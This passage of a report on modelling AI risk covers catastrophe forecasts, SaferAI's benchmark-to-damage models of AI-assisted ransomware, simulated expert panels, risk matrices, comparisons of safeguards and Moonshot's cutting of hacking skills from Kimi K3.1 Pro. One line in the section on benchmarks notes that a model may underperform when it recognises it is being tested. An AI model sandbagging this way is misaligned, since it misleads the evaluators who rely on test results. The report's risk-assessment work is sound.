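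In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. Changing the number of steps would not settle this kind of disagreement, because it is also about what AI systems and the people building them will do.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also push an estimate up. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many separate routes to an outcome and gives each too high a probability. If there are ten independent routes and each really has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%. Someone who hesitates to go below 5%, and so gives each route a 5% chance, will get about 40%.

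Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the right answer if they are right, so analysts can keep doing it despite these two errors. But the errors are a reason to distrust a result that changes a lot when someone splits or merges the steps. A fairer test than Carlsmith's would be to give one group of experts a short version of the chain and another group a long version.

### Forecasting without a pathway

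Another check is to ask people directly for the probability of the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted certain safeguards.

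Those forecasts are conditional on a test result, like a step in a pathway, but they cover everything between the test and the epidemic in a single estimate. A policymaker learns that the experts consider the capability dangerous, but not which part of the pathway worries the experts.

The institute also runs a regular panel of experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, where a catastrophe means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. The panel's 0.3% covers several years and a disaster thousands of times as deadly as the one in the other 0.3% estimate, which is for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths in a single year.

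In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts from AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with a short rationale. The published figure is the median of four models' forecasts. At launch, it was 0.47% for an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The 2050 figure was three times the expert panel's.

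The models' forecast for the next 12 months was only 0.01%. If the risk stayed at that level, it would add up to about 0.04% by the end of 2030, so the models' forecasts for 2030 imply a steep rise. Each model's forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when it assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it had predicted.

These forecasts deserve some weight because, in July 2026, an AI model matched the accuracy of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on the institute's benchmark. But a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, so it gives little evidence of how well models can forecast a catastrophe in 2050. The four models also come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and may make similar mistakes. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 varied from 1.5% to 7.5%.

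The MIT survey's main result looks far more alarming. The estimated chance of catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. On CARMA's scale, these 18 risks are at likelihood level 8, while both of the institute's forecasts for 2030 are at level 6.

Much of the difference comes from the definition of a catastrophe:

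| Estimate | What counts |
|---|---|
| MIT survey | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy |
| Expert panel and AI models | At least 10% of the world's population killed |
| Carlsmith | Permanent loss of most of humanity's potential |

During a pilot, the organisers raised the survey's low financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks were already causing more than that in damage each year. An expert who added up losses over all five years could still count $20 billion a year as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

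Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its participants were specialists in AI risk with no known record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. This difference doesn't show which group is right, since specialists may know about dangers that generalists miss.

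The survey also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute's automated forecasts are medians. The difference could matter a lot, because the survey's experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

Loose wording causes similar confusion outside surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 25% chance of human extinction. But in the 2025 interview, he gave that figure as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much less severe than extinction.

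The survey's 18 risks are not independent, and the experts never estimated the chance that at least one would lead to catastrophe. Some of the risks even overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Treating the risks as independent and giving each a 10% chance would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely by 2030, but the survey doesn't support that calculation.

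## Linking test results to expected harm: the case of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues want risk models to support specific claims linking test scores to harm, for example that a score above a certain level makes it 90% certain that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A developer could use such a claim to interpret its newest model's better score on a hacking test, which it couldn't do with a forecast of catastrophe by 2030. SaferAI has tried to link scores to damage for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to leave some data.

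SaferAI's method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors they can estimate, work out the risk without AI, pick test results that might signal a change in that risk, estimate how much AI adds, and combine the estimates in a simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies these steps to nine scenarios.

### Choosing scenarios and building a chain

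The researchers built nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from hobbyists to the best-funded state agencies, and the attacks from invoice fraud to sabotage of the power grid. The researchers kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and different from one another, and in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of this last condition, the scenarios are not a fair sample of cyberattacks, and if AI raises the risk in most of them, that is partly because of how the researchers chose them.

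They published one scenario in full. A criminal group of about ten people, with resources of roughly $1 million, breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that is reachable from the internet. The group copies the company's files and encrypts the originals. It then demands a ransom for unlocking the files and keeping the copies private. The risk equation has four factors:

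yearly damage = number of groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The third factor covers a whole chain of stages, which the researchers took from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' techniques mentioned earlier. They left out any stage that an attack could do without or that other stages already covered. For example, evading defences has no stage of its own, because the chance of success at every other stage already allows for the attackers being caught. They treated preparation as certain to succeed, which left nine uncertain stages:

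| Stage | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network (initial access) | 60% |
| Running malicious code (execution) | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights (privilege escalation) | 70% |
| Finding the important systems (discovery) | 85% |
| Reaching other machines (lateral movement) | 65% |
| Gathering files (collection) | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the malicious code (command and control) | 90% |
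| Sending the files out (exfiltration) | 85% |
| Encrypting the files (impact) | 80% |

Each figure assumes that the attackers have passed the earlier stages. Multiplied together, they give a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds.

### Estimating the risk without AI

Criminals don't report their activities, so the baseline relies on rough inferences. To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from larger gangs. They assumed that about 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, and that 40% of the groups still included both steal and encrypt files. About 29% of ransomware attackers get in through a software flaw, which leaves roughly ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

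The researchers estimated the number of attempts a group makes each year in three ways. They got 150 from its working time, 350 from its likely number of past successes, and 400 from its need for a steady income. They settled on 200. The two higher estimates are based on an assumed success rate of about 10%, but the rate in the finished model is 6.4%. Using that rate, the estimate from past successes would be nearly 550 attempts a year.

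A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay. The total is about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. The paper's own ranges show how much each could matter if the others stayed the same:

| Factor | Low, most likely and high values | Total at the low value | Total at the high value |
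|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1, 10, 40 | $10 million | $410 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 75, 200, 500 | $38 million | $256 million |
| Chance of getting in | 25%, 60%, 90% | $43 million | $154 million |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.3 million, $0.65 million, $1.5 million | $60 million | $213 million |

The number of groups has the widest range and no natural upper limit. A probability, by contrast, can't exceed 100%, so the total would rise only to $171 million even if attackers always got in.

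The researchers checked the baseline against known ransom payments. Their figures imply about $2.1 million in ransom for each ten-person group. If the estimated 3,000 people in the trade all earned at that rate, victims worldwide would pay roughly $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million they paid in 2024. This somewhat supports the estimate of income per group. But it doesn't test the number of groups of this type, which is the least certain factor in the model, because the result would be the same whether there were one or 40.

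### A first attempt with one stage

To estimate the effect of AI, the analyst needs a key risk indicator, a measurable signal that stands in for something harder to observe. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested whether a benchmark score could serve as one. They used Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" tasks in which the solver has to get past a program's defences to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench includes the fastest human team's solving time for each task, which gives a rough measure of difficulty.

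The pilot covered one stage of an attack on a large company, the creation and use of malicious software. Professional forecasters put the chance of success without AI at 25%. At a two-hour online workshop, experts looked at five tasks that take people between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the chance of success if that task was the hardest the attackers' AI could solve.

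The experts estimated 30–35% with the AI of the time and 40–65% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Some participants noticed that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. One reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of how much an AI would help in real attacks, where many problems are tangled together, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. A higher score wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both groups assumed that the AI could solve the tasks. The researchers concluded that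 the field needs tests closer to real attacks more than it needs additional puzzles.

### From a test score to a probability

For the full model, SaferAI's researchers looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks. They wanted tests that were realistic, credible and still difficult for AI, with fixed scoring and tasks they could rank by difficulty. They chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them, but it has no good measure of difficulty. The researchers therefore had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check some of them.

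They then assigned one benchmark to each factor. They used BountyBench to estimate the first three stages and the numbers of groups and attempts, and Cybench to estimate the later stages and the damage. Some of these matches are weak. For example, they used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays because its cryptography tasks may indicate how well attackers can encrypt files. The researchers concede that neither benchmark is ideal for this, and that ransom size may have little to do with either.

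The model also needs to know the hardest task an AI can solve, but real systems don't solve tasks in a neat order. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers was from an OpenAI coding agent that had found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The researchers added up these ranks and looked for the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that:

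3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

The calculation therefore treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it failed 12 of them, and ignores three much harder tasks that it solved. An expert who reasons from the description of the 14th task is judging a system with different abilities from the one tested.

### What nine experts estimated

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join a Delphi study of the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed. To save time, they left out the four stages that already had at least an 85% chance of success. For the other factors, the experts considered five tasks from the relevant benchmark. A typical question was how likely attackers would be to gain administrator rights if they had an AI that could solve every task up to a given one. Each expert gave 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, then discussed them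 with the others and revised them. The study took eight weeks.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. Some thought AI would bring new groups into cybercrime. Others argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier, because newcomers have to be accepted by an established gang. One such gang demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

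Few of the experts seemed to allow consistently for the possibility that they were wrong. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. The correlation between an answer's distance from the others and the width of its range was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, and it averaged 0.38. One estimate was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

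### Combining the estimates by simulation

Multiplying the most likely values gives one total, but it doesn't show how uncertain that total is. Monte Carlo simulation does this by repeating the calculation many times with randomly chosen values. The researchers turned each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution, in which values near the best guess are more common. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them. Two draws might look like this:

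14 groups × 150 attempts × 0.04 × $1 million = $84 million

30 groups × 300 attempts × 0.10 × $1.2 million = $1.08 billion

After 100,000 draws, the analyst sorts the totals. If 5,000 of them are above a certain figure, the experts' estimates imply a 5% chance that the true total is higher than that figure. Using one expert at a time preserves some of the links between answers, since an expert who is pessimistic about one stage may be pessimistic about the others.

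The average total is often higher than the product of the most likely values, because many of the ranges stretch further upward than downward. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of groups could range from 1 to 40, with 10 the most likely, the average would be 13.5. If attempts per group ranged from 75 to 500, with 200 the most likely, the average would be about 229. Multiplying these averages gives about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 in the simple calculation.

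The published simulation of the ransomware scenario, which uses estimates from a language model, gave these totals:

| Expected yearly damage | With the best AI of October 2025 | With an AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that it is lower than | $9 million | $30 million |
| Most likely | $103 million | $196 million |
| 5% chance that it is higher than | $1.7 billion | $2.9 billion |

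The difference between the baseline of $102 million and the $103 million estimate for the AI of 2025 doesn't measure how much damage that AI added, because the baseline is a product of most likely values and the estimate is the peak of a simulated distribution, which can be far below the average. The ranges also describe uncertainty about average damage, so they don't show how bad an unusually bad year could be.

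### Letting language models play the experts

Running a human panel for each scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a network defender and a malware analyst. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human panel's estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts' did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

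The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because the same model simulated all five. They sometimes estimated that an AI that could solve harder tasks would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks, which makes no sense if the first AI can solve all the easier tasks too.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested such panels more thoroughly. (Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber models.) They asked panels run on several language models to predict an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was about five percentage points. The predictions became poor when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, which suggests that the panels relied on prior information about particular systems. The study is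 good evidence that such panels can predict benchmark scores, but not that they can predict cybercrime.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated both of SaferAI's expert studies and found agreement on most quantities. One persistent gap in the ransomware study came from an ambiguous question. After they clarified which earlier events the panel should assume, the estimates became consistent. Such problems are much easier to find and fix with a simulated panel, because researchers can read all its reasoning and ask again the same day.

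### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The largest increase was in the scenario where amateur criminals trick companies into paying false invoices, because AI can write convincing personal emails and research their recipients. An AI that solved both benchmarks raised the estimates further.

In some scenarios, the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per group was never the largest cause. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would also raise the risk of arrest. The ransomware models showed little sign that AI would let criminals move on to larger companies. Attacks on small companies grew much more than attacks on larger ones.

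In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 1 to 40 groups, with 10 the most likely, and a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15. The average falls from 13.5 to 10, and the estimated risk falls by about a quarter, although the expert never suggested that AI would reduce the number of groups.

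*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Comparisons between factors are safer but still need care, because eight of the nine scenarios rely entirely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI.

### Where the mapping could fail

**Benchmarks stop being informative.** GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. By October 2025, the best result the researchers used was 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a slightly smaller set of tasks. AI has improved a lot since then, so the results for an AI that solves both benchmarks are probably now a better guide to what the strongest models could do for an attacker. But SaferAI's method assigns the same risk to any two models that solve every task, even if one is far more dangerous.

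SaferAI is working to add other indicators, including tests on simulated computer networks, records of how models behave during tests, and reports of real incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that the chance of success in cyber tasks rises in a regular way as models become more capable. If that pattern continues, analysts could extend the mapping to stronger models. The paper finds the evidence on biological risks more uneven. It also warns that a model may underperform when it recognises that it is being tested.

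Tests leave out much of a real attack. An uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, would measure more directly how much AI helps. Such studies can take months, while new models come out much faster. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past studies to train a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new studies only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set threshold. This would replace some expert judgement with data, but the predictions could fail for a model with abilities that earlier models lacked.

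**Defenders use AI too.** SaferAI's models keep defences fixed, on the assumption that attackers adopt new tools sooner. Suppose AI raises the attackers' chance of getting in from 60% to 75%, while better monitoring lowers their chance of running malicious code from 50% to 40%:

Before: 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

After: 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30

The attackers' gain disappears, whereas a model that included only the first change would show a 25% increase in risk. The models also assume that attackers can get past every safeguard on the AI itself, so the results show what could happen if those safeguards fail.

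As AI removes one obstacle to an attack, further progress at that stage matters less and the remaining obstacles matter more. Raising the success rate at one stage from 50% to 100% doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but raising it from 90% to 100% increases that chance by only 11%. In the human panel's estimates, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than reaching other machines for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the AI of 2025. A defender who relied on the earlier ranking could spend money in the wrong place. A benchmark that tracks only the obstacle AI is removing would also become less useful for estimating the total risk.

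### If AI finds more software flaws

One middle step in the chain connects an AI's skill at finding software flaws to a criminal's use of those flaws. If the number of flaws recorded in a year doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers still exploited 1% of them, the number exploited would rise from 500 to 1,000.

A constant share of a larger total still means more exploited flaws:

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

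50,000 × 0.01 = 500

Attackers would then be exploiting twice as many flaws, but the number of attacks would not necessarily double. Criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. In SaferAI's scenario, a group is limited mainly by its working time, since there are already plenty of vulnerable companies. A ten-person group that can manage 200 attempts a year won't make 400 just because there are more flaws to exploit, though it may be able to choose easier targets.

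The number of recorded flaws is also an ambiguous indicator of risk. A flaw enters the records when someone reports it, and a report often leads to a repair. If defenders' AI finds a flaw that criminals would have discovered a year later, the count rises even though the risk may have fallen. But if companies can't install repairs as fast as they arrive, criminals can also use the published reports to find flaws that haven't been repaired yet.

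The share of flaws exploited is also uncertain, because it counts only exploitation that somebody has noticed, and criminals may not yet have exploited the newest flaws. An analyst could use such figures to revise the estimated chance that an attacker gets in, but would need separate data on how many attempts criminals make and how many succeed.

### Asking about the damage directly

One critic of SaferAI's models suggested the simpler approach of describing a new AI system to experts in detail and asking them how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts can then allow for reactions that the chain leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, for example, more criminals will join in. If losses become severe, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. The critic thought such reactions could matter more than precise estimates for each stage.

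SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that some older studies of expert judgement support breaking a problem into parts. Two experts may answer a broad question differently because they have imagined different attacks.

The critic was not persuaded by the argument that narrow questions produce more agreement. If experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they may be rejecting the organisers' choice of how to combine the stages. The researchers accepted that the assumptions of fixed defences and independent factors are serious weaknesses, and that they hadn't tested whether better answers about the stages lead to a better total. They would like to use both methods and compare the results.

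The critic is probably right that, for predicting total damage, the missing reactions matter more than a few percentage points at one stage. But the researchers pointed out that a single total can't show which stage contributes most to the risk, so it wouldn't help a company choose between offline backups and faster repairs. If separate panels used the two methods and one total came out five times as high, the researchers could ask the panel with the higher figure what it had included that the chain did not.

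## Combining pathways and using them to choose safeguards

An assessment usually produces many pathways. The triage model could misrank septic patients, lose its servers on a busy night, or give a tired doctor the wrong drug dose. A health minister deciding whether to keep the model has to judge all of these together.

CARMA's workbook looks up each scenario's risk level in a risk matrix, a grid of severity and likelihood. Wisakanto and colleagues use these values:

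| Likelihood level | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (1 in 10 or more) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 (1 in 100 or more) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

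A triage fault that hospitals find within a week has a 1.8% chance of occurring each year and would kill about two people, so its risk level is 4. One that lasts three months has a 1.2% chance and would kill 25, so its level is 5.

The matrix is quick to use, but it can put risks in the wrong order. Severity level 2 ends at about 700 deaths, so a 90% chance of 690 deaths (621 expected deaths) gets risk level 5, while a 2% chance of 710 deaths (14 expected deaths) gets level 6. The matrix can also give very different risks the same level. Level 5 covers both the three-month triage fault, with 0.3 expected deaths a year, and a 1 in 200,000 chance of a disaster that kills 400 million people, with 2,000 expected deaths a year.

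A large improvement can also leave the rating unchanged. Likelihood levels 7 and 8 give the same result at severity levels 1, 2 and 6, so a vendor that cut the chance of the three-month fault from 50% to 1.2% would get the same rating. Dividing a scenario can make it look safer. A 12% chance of a severity 3 disaster rates as risk level 7, but if an assessor enters it as a 6% chance in winter and a 6% chance in summer, each entry rates as level 6. The matrix is useful for sorting a long list of scenarios, but assessors need the underlying probabilities to make close decisions.

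### The report card and the highest risk level

The workbook collects the results in a report card. The card shows the highest risk level that assessors found for each aspect group, such as reasoning or operational affordances, and for the whole system. Separate columns show which results came from single aspects, pairs of aspects, or propagation operators. The card is accompanied by a tally of all scenarios and a log of the assessors' reasoning.

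Assessors can also group the pathways by six systemic dimensions:

- erosion of the social fabric
- unravelling of the economic system
- failure of critical infrastructure
- breakdown of governance
- environmental breakdown
- disintegration of public health

The sepsis fault belongs under public health. A server failure at all 200 hospitals belongs under both public health and critical infrastructure, so adding up harm across the dimensions would count it twice. Whoever commissions the assessment can replace the six dimensions with others. A health ministry might well do so, because nearly every triage pathway would fall under public health.

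Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest level because an average could hide a serious danger. One scenario at level 8 and 19 at level 1 have an average of only 1.35. But the highest level stays the same whether a system has one scenario at that level or 20. Suppose 20 independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of happening during the assessment period. The chance that at least one happens is:

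1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

Each scenario alone is at the bottom of likelihood level 7, but together they are at level 8. If all of them are at severity level 3, the report card shows a risk level of 6, even though the chance of at least one such disaster would justify a 7.

The combined chance depends on how the scenarios are related:

| Relationship between the 20 scenarios | Chance of at least one |
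|---|---|
| One cause triggers all of them | 1% |
| Half of each scenario's risk comes from a shared cause | About 10% |
| They are independent | 18% |
| No two can happen in the same period | 20% |

The expected number of scenarios that happen is 0.2 in every row. If each scenario kills 40 people, the expected harm is eight deaths, but a cause that triggers all 20 scenarios would kill 800 people at once and raise the severity from level 2 to level 3. An analyst can therefore add up expected harms without knowing how the scenarios are related, but needs that information to judge the worst case.

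Adding risk estimates works only if each harm is counted once. CARMA's taxonomy allows aspects to overlap, so one assessor might enter "the model misranks patients without a fever" and another "nurses trust the queue too much". Both entries describe the same deaths, so adding them would double the estimate from 0.33 deaths a year to 0.67. Reporting only the highest risk level avoids this error, which helps when assessors have written hundreds of entries. A better solution is to merge entries that describe the same deaths, then report the chance of at least one event at each severity level alongside the highest risk level.

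Even a careful estimate of total risk covers only the pathways that somebody wrote down. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe.

### Finding the best place for a safeguard

The event tree for the triage model, with the larger number of deaths from all infections, gives this expected harm:

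0.1 × 0.3 × (0.6 × 1.9 + 0.4 × 25) ≈ 0.33 deaths a year

The analyst can change one number at a time to see where a safeguard would help most:

| Change | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Halve the chance of a faulty update | 0.17 |
| Halve the chance that tests miss the fault | 0.17 |
| Halve the chance that discovery takes three months | 0.20 |
| Find the quickly discovered faults in a day instead of a week | 0.30 |

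Responding faster to faults that hospitals already find quickly would achieve little. Halving the number of faulty updates has the same effect as halving the share that tests miss, because the two numbers are multiplied together. The choice depends on which is cheaper to halve.

Suppose the ministry is considering two safeguards. The vendor could add more patients with unusual symptoms to its tests, or the hospitals could recheck every older patient in the waiting room once an hour.

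In the Bayesian network from earlier, the tests missed 90% of narrow faults, which affect only patients with unusual symptoms. If better tests miss only 30% of them, 4.5% of all faults get past the tests and last three months, and another 10.5% get past the tests but last only a week:

0.1 × (0.105 × 1.9 + 0.045 × 25) ≈ 0.13 deaths a year

The tests now miss half as many faults as before. Expected deaths fall by even more, 60%, because the extra faults the tests catch are the kind that hospitals are slow to notice.

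Hourly rechecks act after the fault has reached the hospitals. Suppose they let staff rescue 80% of the affected patients instead of half. Deaths then fall by 60% however long the fault lasts, again to about 0.13 a year.

The two safeguards are equally good on this pathway, but their costs differ greatly. Suppose the new tests cost $200,000 a year. They prevent about 0.2 deaths, so each death prevented costs about $1 million. If the hospitals see three million older patients a year and spend an extra three minutes on each, rechecks take 150,000 hours of nursing time. At $50 an hour, they cost $7.5 million, or about $37 million per death prevented.

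However, rechecks also help patients who get worse for reasons unrelated to the triage model. If rechecks save five such patients a year, the cost falls to about $1.4 million per death prevented. An analyst who looked only at the sepsis pathway would reject a safeguard that might be well worth having.

Analysts also can't simply add together the benefits of safeguards on the same pathway. With better tests already in place, rechecks would prevent only about 0.08 more deaths a year from this fault, because fewer faults would reach the hospitals.

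The ranking of the safeguards is often more reliable than the estimated total. If the real chance of a faulty update is 5% instead of 10%, both safeguards prevent half as many deaths from the fault, but better tests are still the cheaper way to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between different risk models on the best safeguard may matter more for a decision than the accuracy of any one estimate.

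### When risk takes another route

Attackers look for a way around a safeguard. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, criminals get into a company through a software flaw 60% of the time, and the expected damage is $102 million a year. If companies repair flaws faster and cut that 60% to 20%, the expected damage falls to $34 million, provided the criminals carry on as before. But if they can switch to fake emails that work 45% of the time, it falls only to $77 million. Offline backups limit the damage whichever way the criminals get in.

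Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first 100 fake emails fail will write the next one differently. A risk model that gives every attempt the same independent chance of success will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in.

People change their behaviour in response to a safeguard, even when it guards against a software fault, which can't adapt. Nurses who have to recheck older patients every hour may check younger ones less often, and a manager who hears that the vendor's tests have improved may decide that the department needs fewer nurses. Analysts can look for such effects by adding the safeguard to the chain and tracing backward from the harm again to see how it could still happen.

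### Checking that a safeguard works

A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard is working. Campos and colleagues pair each one with a key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test. Once the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach its own set value. Both are tied to a risk tolerance, the level of risk that society is willing to accept. Fixing any two of the three determines the third.

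The vendor could plant narrow faults in copies of the model and count how many the triage tests catch. If the ministry tolerates 0.2 expected deaths a year, the tests in the example have to catch about half of the narrow faults. Doubling the number of updates would roughly double the number of faulty ones, and the tests would then have to catch about 80% of the narrow faults to keep expected deaths within the same limit.

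The number of patients in the test set would be a worse indicator, because the vendor could double it without adding anyone who has an infection but no fever. There also have to be enough planted faults, because if the tests catch 10 out of 20, the true detection rate could easily be 30% or 70%.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example for cyberattacks. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, its developer has to protect the model's weights to a specified security standard to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't meet the standard, it has to stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't reliably link benchmark scores and safeguards to levels of risk.

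### Removing knowledge from a model

A developer can also intervene at the start of a chain by changing the knowledge stored in a model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies or monitor how people use them, so it has few chances to intervene later.

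Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training and measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
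| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek | 85.7% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test in more detail. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. Moonshot had traced the hacking ability to security content in the model's general training data and to security exercises in a later training stage, in which the model practises tasks for rewards. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

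The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but reduced its successes by only about a tenth. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with much more later-stage training. The cuts reversed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement in hacking over Kimi K3.

This is probably because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Removing knowledge may work better where the danger depends on particular facts, such as how to grow a certain pathogen, but the Kimi results are not evidence of that.

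The cuts probably affect the world less than they affect the model. A criminal who wants the best free hacking tool can use DeepSeek's model, so the cuts lowered the best score available to that person only from 90.5% to 85.7%. Someone with enough computing power could also train the downloaded model on the material that was cut.

The published comparison is still useful. Maier notes that developers rarely publish results for the same system both with and without a safeguard, and an analyst needs both to estimate what the safeguard achieves.

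### Deciding how much risk is too much

A pathway model can estimate a risk, but people have to decide how much risk to accept. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set this limit, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

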